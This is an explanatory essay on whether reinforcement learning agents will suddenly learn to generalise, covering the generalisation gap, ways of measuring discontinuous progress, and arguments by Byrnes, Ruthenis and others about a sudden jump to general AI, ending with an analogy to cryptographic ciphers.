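# Whether Reinforcement Learning Agents Will Suddenly Learn to Generalise

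## What the generalisation gap is and what would count as a sudden jump

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play games and control robots, and more recently to train language models that write software and operate computers. These systems often do well on the tasks they practised and worse on new ones. Researchers disagree about how this gap will shrink. Some expect a single advance to close most of it at once, causing a jump in what AI can do. Others expect it to shrink gradually, or quickly but continuously. They disagree partly because "generalise" and "sudden" can each mean several things.

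### How reinforcement learning works

An RL problem consists of an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is whatever the agent acts on, such as a video game, a simulated robot arm or a folder of computer code. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

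*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem, the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a reward function, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Learning means adjusting π to increase the expected sum of rewards, called the return.

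A reinforcement learning agent might be a program that steers a character through a maze. The state is the character's position, the actions are the four directions, and the reward is 100 points at the exit, minus a point for every step. The program starts by moving at random. When a run ends at the exit, the learning algorithm raises the probability of the moves that led there, and over thousands of runs the program learns a short path. Nobody tells the program which moves are right. It also gathers its own training data, since its moves determine which parts of the maze it reaches.

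Language models fit the same scheme. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model serves as the policy. It takes the state as text and outputs an action, which may be an answer to a question or a command to a tool such as a web browser.

RL comes late in the training of such a model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on two models it released that year, describes the process in unusual detail. In pretraining, the larger model learned to predict the next token across 30 trillion tokens, most of them text. It then went through mid-training, on material that included records of agents at work, and a short supervised stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. RL followed. For each update, the team drew 1,568 tasks and had the model attempt each one 16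 times, which makes about 25,000 attempts of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Automatic tests and other language models graded the attempts, and the algorithm changed the model's weights to make the better attempts in each group of 16 more likely. The team dropped any group in which all 16 attempts passed or all 16 failed, because the grades did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes two sources of reward. In RL from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer and supplies the reward. In RL with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on a check, such as whether the code passed its tests. Developers adopted human feedback mainly to make models helpful and safe. They now use verifiable rewards to teach reasoning and agentic skills, so this kind of training is the most relevant to generalisation.

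### The generalisation gap

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the traditional RL problem assumes identical training and testing environments. An agent trained in one maze, for example, was tested in the same maze. For a long time, researchers therefore had little reason to measure generalisation. Newer benchmarks use different sets of environments for training and testing. In Procgen, a set of video games from OpenAI that generate their levels from a random number, researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels and then test it on the full range of levels the game can produce. Held-out environments are those that researchers keep out of training so that they can test the agent on them.

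The generalisation gap is the difference between the two results. In the definition that Kirk and colleagues use, slightly simplified,

Gap(π) = R_train(π) − R_test(π)

where R_train is the policy's expected return averaged over the training environments and R_test is the same average over the held-out ones. Suppose the maze program trains on 50 mazes and comes to average 90 points on them. On mazes it has never seen, it averages 60. Its gap is 30 points.

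A small gap does not prove skill. A program that moves at random might average 4 points on both old and new mazes, which gives it a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it. The gap still adds some information. Another program might average 62 on the training mazes and 58 on new ones. Its test score is slightly worse than that of the program that averaged 90 and 60, but someone who had to use one of them in an unfamiliar building might sensibly prefer it, because its performance is less likely to fall far below its training results.

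The size of the gap also depends on how much the new environments differ from the training ones. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) restricts its definition to test environments from the same source as the training ones, such as new mazes from the same maze generator. A robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a real kitchen faces a harder test, because reality differs from the simulator in ways that practice in the simulator can't reveal. For a language-model agent, the task may be new, or only the harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its instructions. *MiMo-V2.6* describes varying the harness during training to keep the model's way of working from becoming tied to one.

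Such gaps occur in practice. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the video game Amidar. It lost about nine tenths of its reward when they changed one line segment on the board. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that RL improved language-model agents less in held-out environments than in familiar ones.

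Part of a measured gap can come from the benchmark rather than the learner. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot that perceives only the position and speed of its joints at a single instant. If the experimenter changes the strength of gravity between training and testing, the best action changes too, but the robot can't detect the change from what it perceives, so no policy can be optimal in both conditions. Irpan and Song therefore propose that a fair benchmark should admit at least one policy that is optimal in every environment. This usually means giving the agent more information, or a memory from which it could work out the gravity. Without such a policy, some of the gap would remain however good learning algorithms became.

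### The human generalisation gap

When people say that AI systems generalise badly, they are often making a different comparison, between machines and humans. The human generalisation gap is how much worse machines are than humans at learning from little experience and at transferring what they learn to new tasks. The first of these abilities is called sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

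An agent can have almost no generalisation gap and a very large human generalisation gap. For example, an agent might practise a driving game on a million computer-generated tracks, then average 95 points on those tracks and 94 on new ones, a generalisation gap of one point. A person new to the game averages 90 after half an hour and 20 tracks, so the agent has practised on 50,000 times as many tracks. Both then switch to a boat-racing game with the same controls. The person does badly for a minute or two and recovers. The agent's earlier practice barely helps, and it scores almost nothing until it has practised on several hundred thousand more tracks, when it finally plays as well as it did before.

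The example also shows that developers can close one gap without narrowing the other. An agent trained on a million tracks will meet hardly any new track that is really unfamiliar. Wider training shrinks the generalisation gap by leaving fewer situations outside the training, even if the agent has not become any better at learning. Evidence that agents now do well in held-out environments therefore does not by itself show whether they learn as people do, and anyone who predicts that "the gap" will close suddenly should say which gap they mean.

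The larger MiMo language model was trained on 27 trillion tokens in the text-only part of its pretraining, or roughly 20 trillion words. A person who took in 30,000 words a day for twenty years would reach about 220 million, so the model's training text was some 90,000 times as large. This comparison is crude because it leaves out everything people learn by sight and touch, and because the model ends up with far more facts than any one person. But correcting for either seems unlikely to remove the difference.

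### Measuring a jump

We need a measure of suddenness to distinguish a gap that narrows by a few points a year from one that vanishes between one system and the next. The most developed measure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this standard, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007.

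AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure the size of a discontinuity. A researcher collects past values of the metric, decides what trend they followed, calculates how many years that trend would have needed to reach the new value, and subtracts the years that actually passed. For example, if a metric was 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the years that passed are subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of expected progress all at once gives a discontinuity of zero. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

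The choice of trend matters a lot. Suppose a metric stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. At that rate, next year's system would score 110, but it actually scores 250.

On a straight-line trend of 10 points a year, the rise of 150 points equals 15 years of progress. One year has passed, so the discontinuity is 14 years.

Now suppose the trend was growth of 10% a year. The expected score is again 110, but the yearly gains grow, so the trend would reach 250 after n years, where 100 × 1.1ⁿ = 250. That gives n = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 9.6. Subtracting the year that passed gives a discontinuity of about 8.6 years.

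The same event is a substantial discontinuity if the past trend is a straight line, but falls short of the ten-year mark if the trend is 10% annual growth. Past data may not show which trend is right. The scores in the two preceding years were 90 and 80 on the straight line and 90.9 and 82.6 on the 10% trend, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. AI Impacts leaves the choice to the researcher's judgement and leans towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases, which tends to make jumps look smaller. The measure is still useful, because a jump of several hundred years would count as a discontinuity under almost any reasonable choice of curve. But the measured size of a jump near the threshold depends partly on which curve the researcher chooses.

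The method also doesn't work when a metric starts at zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which this method counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases. The same problem would arise with a metric like "number of agents that learn a new trade as fast as a person". AI Impacts argues that if a new ability matters, some broader quantity that people were already tracking should jump too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. A claim that generalisation has jumped is therefore easiest to check on a broad measure with a long record.

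### Four claims in one word

Someone who predicts a sudden jump may mean that it will be large, that it will be quick in calendar time, that it will be unexpected, or that it will come before general AI exists. These claims are largely independent, so evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The size of a discontinuity is separate from the speed of progress. The 95-year discontinuity in the example above could have built up over five years, while a metric that has always doubled every month grows about four-thousandfold a year without any discontinuity. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to come before AI that is incredibly powerful, probably by some years. The essay points out that progress would still be continuous if that interval were short, as long as the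 intermediate systems existed.

Whether a change is a sudden jump is also separate from whether it surprises people, which depends on what they knew. When past data are sparse or noisy, a new point can fall far from the best-fitting line without being very surprising. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend. Even a robust discontinuity might not surprise the engineers who built the system, and a smooth rise can surprise members of the public who weren't following it.

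A sudden jump could come before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) named two hypotheses that writers on AI had tended to conflate: "sudden emergence", a jump to AGI from a world of much weaker systems, and "explosive aftermath", a jump from AGI to something far more capable. *Sudden emergence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, explains that it is often unclear which of these a speaker means by "hard takeoff".

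Garfinkel described sudden emergence more concretely in an interview, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. At first there are only narrow systems with modest effects on the world. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, a single system appears that is about as able as a person at most mental tasks, a "brain in a box". He called the alternative smooth expansion, in which AI systems take on more human tasks each year and individual systems become more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of it. An explosive aftermath could follow either path, but need not. A sudden closing of the generalisation gap belongs under sudden emergence, since it would be a way of arriving at general AI. Arguments about what such an AI would do next do not bear on it directly.

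The difference matters because gradual progress leaves time to test systems slightly below human level and to involve governments, while a sudden takeoff comes with little warning, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a debate between Christiano and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### The three views

The sudden view is that a new and much more powerful kind of learning method will take AI from limited systems to general ones in one large step. *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* defends this view but concedes that such breakthroughs are rare.

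On the gradual view, many separate improvements will narrow both gaps, and slightly weaker systems will be in use before any system that generalises as well as a person.

On the third view, AI systems that do AI research will make progress very fast, but each step will be only a little quicker than the last. This progress may therefore feel like a jump without strictly being a discontinuity.

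## The case for a sudden jump

The argument for a sudden jump has four premises:

- Skill in every domain rests on one general learning algorithm, or on a few ideas.
- Versions of that algorithm that lack a part achieve little.
- Once the algorithm works, it works in many domains at once.
- Observers can see how well AI systems perform, but not how near anyone is to the missing idea.

If all of this is true, AI could look limited until shortly before it becomes general. The premises depend on one another. For example, if incomplete versions were useful, developers would release them, and ability would rise in steps even if a single simple algorithm eventually made AI general.

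Yudkowsky is the best-known holder of this view. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critic's essay, describes the "foom" scenario he made popular, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI that improves itself. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the question as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

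In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects a similarly sharp change but doesn't think it requires self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to speed it up, the controversial step has already happened, because the same competence would carry over to every other field. His argument is therefore more directly about generalisation than Yudkowsky's.

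In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis makes the boldest claim, that a system either has generality or doesn't. Ruthenis thinks that Yudkowsky and the researchers Nate Soares and John Wentworth hold a similar view, but doesn't claim to speak for them.

### One algorithm behind many skills

Byrnes's main evidence is the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units that together run a nearly uniform learning algorithm from a random start. That algorithm learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. Without any change to it, people can take up industrial design, or get much better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Byrnes infers that a single AI design could learn a similar range of skills.

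An experiment on ferrets gives this some support. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes how Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed a map of cells tuned to particular directions, like the one in the visual cortex but less orderly. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. Part of the cortex can apparently learn from whatever signal reaches it, although the tests measured only crude aspects of vision.

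Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, drew the opposite lesson from anatomy, concluding that intelligence comes from the brain's diversity and not from "any single, perfect principle". The brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, and many of them demonstrably do different jobs.

One reply is that a simple learning algorithm can produce a very complicated result. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code for training an agent to play Pac-Man, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the finished agent. The finished agent may be too complicated for anyone to understand even though the training code is short. Much of the variety in an adult brain could likewise come from learning, but learning alone doesn't easily explain why the brain's regions are laid out similarly in all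 people. Nielsen suggests that a common principle might explain the regions too, as gravity explains the very different motions of comets and planets, but nobody has found such a principle.

### Universal learners

Mathematics gives a more exact reason to think general learning can be simple. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, point out that some algorithms, given unlimited computing power and ever more data, predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. These algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python.

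The standard example is Solomonoff induction. It takes the data so far as a string x of zeros and ones, and considers every program p whose output begins with x. Each of these programs gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

and the predicted chance that the next digit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Suppose the data are 01010101. A program that prints 01 forever might take 20 bits, while one that prints those eight digits and then only zeros might take 30. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so the method strongly expects the alternation to continue.

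A related method, AIXI, adds actions and rewards. It weighs all the programs that could be producing its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is therefore a reinforcement learning agent that needs no special knowledge of any domain.

Neither method can run on a real computer, because there are infinitely many programs to try and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce another digit. Salamon and colleagues also cite a method by Marcus Hutter that solves any problem in a suitable class in at most about five times the shortest provable running time, plus a constant. If that constant is a trillion years, a one-second problem could take a trillion years. These results show that an algorithm can be both simple and general. Salamon and colleagues concede that the mathematics doesn't settle whether such an algorithm can also be fast enough to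 use.

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learner beats the others when averaged across all possible worlds. With limited data, a learner has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others, which helps only where those patterns exist. One algorithm could therefore work for chemistry, cooking and law only if all three share regularities it can use. *Against evolution as an analogy* lists some plausible ones: what has happened before tends to happen again, things consist of other things, and things tend to be localised in time and space.

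### The genome and the apes

The human genome is small enough to suggest that learning starts from a compact design. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, gives the genome's size as about 750 megabytes. Any genetic instructions people need for learning must fit in that space, along with those for the rest of the body.

Nielsen also makes a narrower estimate, using a figure of about 125 million positions, or 250 million bits, for the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. If half of those bits concern the brain, 125 million bits separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's. Even a rough description of the 100 trillion connections in a human brain would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than 500 million times as much. The genes therefore can't specify each connection. They must provide a general plan, with the rest determined by development and learning. Nielsen's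 figure for the difference is old, but the 750-megabyte ceiling doesn't depend on it.

A small design may not be simple. Nielsen's 125 million bits amount to about 25 million English words, some 30 times the length of the King James Bible, which is enough room for one idea or several hundred. Nielsen favours simple principles, but doesn't believe anyone will ever write an AI in under a thousand lines of code.

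Evidence from other animals weakly supports the same conclusion. Salamon and colleagues reason that if intelligence comes from a general design, adding more copies of existing brain structures should increase it. Brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in the octopus lineage, in crows, parrots and elephants, and in primates, which suggests that it isn't very hard to develop. But crows and elephants have much of this ability without having all of it, which counts against the idea that incomplete versions achieve little.

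The argument from human evolution starts from how recently the human and chimpanzee lines separated. This was only about five million years ago, which leaves little time for many new mechanisms to evolve. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. Byrnes takes this as a sign that a fairly simple design can master subjects it never evolved for. On the strongest reading, a small addition to an ape's brain made it possible to learn all these subjects at once, and a small addition to an AI might do the same.

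Christiano made the best-known objection in 2018. Natural selection wasn't favouring skill at science or technology in the apes that came before humans, because those apes gained little from it. Large improvements could therefore have been easy to make for millions of years without occurring. Similarly, someone who has run for years but never swum will improve quickly in the first month of swimming lessons, even if there is no secret to swimming. AI developers, by contrast, work on useful skills all the time, so they should make the easy improvements along the way.

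A defender of the sudden view can reply that developers have blind spots too, because they put money and effort into what already works. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to attract little attention until it does something that language models can't, so developers might favour its early versions as little as natural selection favoured a talent for physics in apes. This reply assumes that early versions are unimpressive, so it can't be used as evidence that they are.

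Culture could also explain the human record. Once people had language, each generation could add to what the last one knew, without a new learning algorithm. Ruthenis answers that language is useful only to a mind that can already plan with unfamiliar concepts, so language and this ability must have appeared together. Both accounts fit the evidence. Ruthenis acknowledges that modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations, and this delay fits the cultural account at least as well as it fits Ruthenis's.

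Developers may also already have the simple core. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Byrnes disagrees. He argues that anyone with a complete theory of the cortex could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does, including founding companies and inventing new sciences, and that the simulations so far are toys. He says nobody has found the core yet because some simple ideas take a long time to discover. Statisticians, for example, were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework.

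### Why an incomplete version might achieve little

A simple algorithm could still arrive gradually. If half of it gave half the benefit, agents' ability would rise as researchers worked out the rest. Progress could also be gradual if researchers had the whole idea early but lacked the computing power to run it cheaply, a possibility that *Secret sauce for intelligence* raises. Anyone who expects a sudden jump must therefore explain why incomplete versions would do badly.

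Ruthenis argues by analogy with Turing completeness. A system of rules is Turing complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and one stack, a memory in which it can reach only the top item, falls just short. It can check whether the brackets in a formula match, however deeply they nest, but not whether a text consists of the same passage twice in a row. With a second stack, it can run any program, and a third adds nothing to what it can compute. Ruthenis expects a similar boundary between systems that apply the kinds of concept they already have and systems that can form a concept of anything and plan with it.

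Ruthenis also points to probability theory, where a few requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules, and suggests that the world may similarly allow only one way to be generally capable. This example is weaker than it looks, because even if there is one correct set of rules, a reasoner who comes close to them does almost as well as one who follows them exactly. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance as well. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Someone who gives each a 51% chance loses only 2 cents.

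The Turing example has a different problem. Its threshold is extremely low, as the first reply to Ruthenis's essay points out. A computer with only one kind of instruction can pass it, and further gains come from more memory and better programs. If general intelligence has a threshold like this, AI may have crossed it long ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s.

Ruthenis answered that general intelligence requires a way to plan with any new concept, as well as Turing completeness. A person who had completely forgotten noughts and crosses, then heard the rules again and had an hour to think, would notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a practice game, and would then easily beat an opponent who moves at random. An ordinary computer can store the rules of any game but cannot plan like this by default. The answer is reasonable, but the analogy then gives little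 support for a sudden jump, because nothing about Turing completeness shows that planning with new concepts is also all-or-nothing.

Byrnes bases his argument on the difference between imitating and figuring things out. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, so even a fairly weak one produces something people can use. He expects a brain-like learner to figure things out from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. He thinks that whatever kept it from far exceeding humans would also keep it from doing anything language models can't already do.

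He guesses that once the new method is clearly relevant, reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people in essentially all domains, will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years, perhaps no time at all. He also thinks that a human-level system could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. These are personal judgements, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't derive them.

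A commenter beneath the essay disputes its estimates, arguing that a 30-page guide could explain much of the core of modern language models, yet those models took years of research. The first brain-like system would probably also be inefficient. It might run in a large data centre and need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Such a system could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone trained a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also get useful results sooner by combining the new method with imitation.

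Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, because a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of understanding. He also can't think of a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he challenges defenders of a smooth path to name one.

His critics suggest that the bottleneck could be a series of separate discoveries. Suppose a brain-like learner needs 20 of them. If each one doubles the learner's efficiency, the first ten improve it about a thousandfold and the last one only doubles it again. If nothing works until all 20 are in place, the whole improvement comes with the last one. The genome has room for 20 discoveries, and the argument for a simple core doesn't show which pattern they would follow.

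Evolution seems to favour the first pattern. Natural selection generally keeps changes that help straight away, so most parts of the brain must have been useful when they appeared. But engineers may add the parts in a different order, so an all-or-nothing path is possible. The first steam engines were crude but worked, whereas someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Developers would usually have good reason to avoid this path, since a partly working version brings in money for the next one. Byrnes thinks this incentive will be weak because experiments will be so cheap, so his low estimate of computing needs matters more than it first appears.

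### Many domains at once

In the comments on a 2021 discussion between Christiano, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Yudkowsky, one participant described general intelligence as something people could invent at a particular time. On this view, every invention is a jump from not having something to having it, and the size of the jump depends on what the invention can do. A word processor is a small jump because it only handles text. General intelligence would be a much larger one because it would bring together particle physics, pharmacology and electrical engineering. The participant called it an "AlphaGo of the entire physical world", after the program that mastered the board game Go.

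Another participant asked whether existing systems already did this, only badly. The language model GPT-3 could continue a story about physical objects, and a Tesla could steer itself along a road. The first participant replied that the car didn't count and that GPT-3 probably didn't either. Much of the disagreement is about whether current systems reason about the physical world poorly or not at all. If they do it poorly, general reasoning improves by degrees, but if they don't do it at all, the first working version is still to come.

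The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's long-running opponent in this debate, who sees the key dispute as the "lumpiness and number of key insights" that general AI needs. In the page's analogy, general AI could be like a car, a single technology that a company can specialise in making, or like a city, a collection of many technologies that nobody invents. The page also quotes a defence of general intelligence from Arbital, an explanatory website, which argues that people do well in a huge range of fields for which they have no instincts, so those fields must share deeper problems that the human mind is good at solving. But according to the same passage, nobody knows how many new algorithms and improvements this took.

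The history of AI gives some reason to expect general ability to consist of many specialised methods. As noted in the first reply to Ruthenis, logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each once seemed to require general intelligence, but researchers found methods for each that worked without it.

Ruthenis attributes this to a very large stock of ready-made procedures. If you tell a language model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. It has never seen the word, but it has a procedure for arithmetic with a slot for any name. With enough procedures at enough levels of abstraction, a model can handle almost any request without being able to invent a new kind of procedure. Ruthenis accepts that a large enough stock would amount to general intelligence, but thinks this may be an extremely inefficient way to get there. A true general learner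 would make less difference if such a stock already covered much of human work.

Byrnes predicts a sudden jump in how fast AI learns, which would close the human generalisation gap. Even after the jump, the AI would still have to learn unfamiliar subjects. His example is a system that has never come across cryptocurrency. It can't answer a question about the subject at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting it understands the subject better than any human expert. An agent could make this jump without scoring any better on its first attempt at an unfamiliar task.

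A related prediction about jobs sometimes comes up here. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, gave evidence for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. When an MP asked for cases where AI had replaced workers instead of helping them, Cohen couldn't give one. He compared the situation to engines replacing horses and said he didn't expect to see much "gradual encroachment". He was talking about when AI would take over people's work and made no claim about a single learning algorithm.

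The jump might also be smaller than its defenders expect. One commenter on Ruthenis's essay argued that even if generality is binary, the sudden change could end at or below human level. Ruthenis had already allowed for something similar, in which the general part of a system might at first have little computing power and little influence over what the system does, so that the inner change comes before any visible one. But Ruthenis sees no reason for progress to stop at human level, because developers would keep training the system. Language models also already receive far more computation than a minimal general learner would need, so if one became general during training, it might pass through the weak stage within a few training steps.

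### Why observers might not see it coming

Test scores don't show progress towards a new idea. Salamon and colleagues argue that if intelligence follows from simple principles, human-level AI is more likely to come from a conceptual breakthrough and to arrive without much warning. Byrnes thinks that very shortly before they succeed, the algorithms behind superintelligence could be about as obscure as probabilistic programming, a minor branch of computing with a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters.

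People also disagree about which kind of system to watch. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025) describes one future in which language models are already general and keep improving smoothly, one in which they suddenly become general, and others in which they never do. Byrnes expects the jump to come from a different kind of system, so on his view even very detailed measurements of language models would miss it.

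Ruthenis adds that people might fail to recognise a weak general learner even after building it. An AI might play a newly invented game well only because the game resembles others it knows. Failing to found a new science proves little, since most people can't do that either. One of Ruthenis's critics suggested removing everything about some field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data, then checking whether the AI could reinvent the field from the problems that first motivated it. Ruthenis had a similar test in mind, in which an AI trained on knowledge up to some date has to make later discoveries. The AI may only need to combine known ideas if the discoveries came soon after that date, while only a genius could pass if they came much later. There may be a suitable gap in between, but Ruthenis didn't know how to find it.

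These difficulties are real, but they also make the theory hard to disprove. In 2023 Ruthenis took language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs as a sign that they weren't general. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 as an example of a problem that resists long effort. If the lack of breakthroughs supported Ruthenis's view, a proof like that should weaken it. A defender can answer that the proof combined existing ideas in a new way, but then it is hard to say what result would count against the theory. And if nobody can tell how near the missing idea is, neither can supporters of the sudden view. We would expect no warning signs whether the idea were a year away, fifty years away or nonexistent.

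## The comparison with cryptographic algorithms

The case for a sudden jump depends on incomplete versions of a general learning algorithm achieving little. One argument that they would achieve little is an analogy with ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A cipher program with one small mistake can produce nothing but garbage until a programmer fixes it, and then work on every message. A general learning algorithm might behave the same way. Researchers could get nearly all of it right, see an agent that learns nothing of interest, and give up on the approach. If someone then corrected the last error, the agent could learn almost anything.

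In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis reached a similar conclusion from Turing completeness. Ciphers are a more useful comparison in one respect, because we can say exactly how they hide a near miss.

### How a small error ruins a cipher

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a cipher that protects much of the traffic on the web. It takes a block of 128 bits (zeros and ones) and a secret key, often also 128 bits long, and scrambles the block in ten rounds. A typical round replaces each byte (eight bits) with another from a fixed table. It then rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and combines the result with bits derived from the key.

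The mixing spreads a one-byte difference between two blocks to four bytes after one round and to all sixteen after two. A change to the key spreads in much the same way, so one wrong key bit changes about half of the 128 output bits, usually between 53 and 75. Two unrelated blocks also differ in about half their bits, so the output from a key with 127 of its 128 bits right looks no closer to the correct output than the output from a random key.

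Mistakes in the program have less uniform effects than mistakes in the key, so even for ciphers, the all-or-nothing pattern depends on where the error is. The fixed table in AES has 256 entries, and encrypting a block takes 160 lookups. If a programmer mistypes one entry, a block still comes out right if it never uses that entry. The chance of this is (255/256)¹⁶⁰, or about 53%. The program also uses the table to prepare the key, but most keys avoid the faulty entry. For those keys, the program encrypts more than half of all blocks correctly. By contrast, a mistake in the mixing step would ruin every block, because every block goes through it.

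### Guessing a 128-bit key

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. An attacker who can only try a key and see whether the message becomes readable needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, or 1.7 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about five billion billion years.

Now suppose that the attacker gets a signal, such as a click, for each correct bit. The attacker tries 0 for the first bit. If it clicks, the bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The same test works for each of the other bits, so the attacker needs at most 128 tests. The key is as long and as secret as before, and the only difference is that the attacker can now tell when a guess is partly correct.

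The signals don't have to be frequent. If the attacker hears a click only when a whole group of 32 bits is right, each group takes at most 2³² guesses. Four groups take at most 17 billion, which is less than a fiftieth of a second's work at a trillion guesses a second. A researcher looking for a general learning algorithm would likewise not need every small improvement to show up in an agent's behaviour, because a few recognisable milestones could make a hopeless search easy.

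Real attackers often look for such milestones outside the cipher's output. For example, a badly written password check compares characters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker can then find the password one character at a time by timing the replies. AI researchers can similarly look at an agent's internal calculations, or test its memory separately from its planning, and may find progress there before the agent's final score improves.

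The comparison could be about code that fails outright, code that runs but is insecure, or a search that gets no indication of how close it is to a solution. Each interpretation would have different implications for the future of AI.

### Code that fails outright

Deep RL (RL with large neural networks) is known for depending on small details. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random numbers it used. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average scores differed so much that they seemed to come from two different algorithms. They also found that different implementations of the same published algorithm could get very different scores.

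Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, studied PPO, a popular algorithm presented as an improvement on an older one, TRPO. PPO's main new idea was a different way to stop the policy from changing too much in one update. But most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from small additions in its code, such as rescaling the rewards and reducing the size of the updates over time. With the same additions, TRPO did about as well.

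Errors of this kind are often silent. *OpenAI Baselines* (2017) describes an agent that played the submarine game Seaquest badly. The program converted the screen to greyscale before passing it to the agent, which made the fish disappear. Nothing crashed, and anyone who hadn't looked at the converted images might have blamed the learning algorithm.

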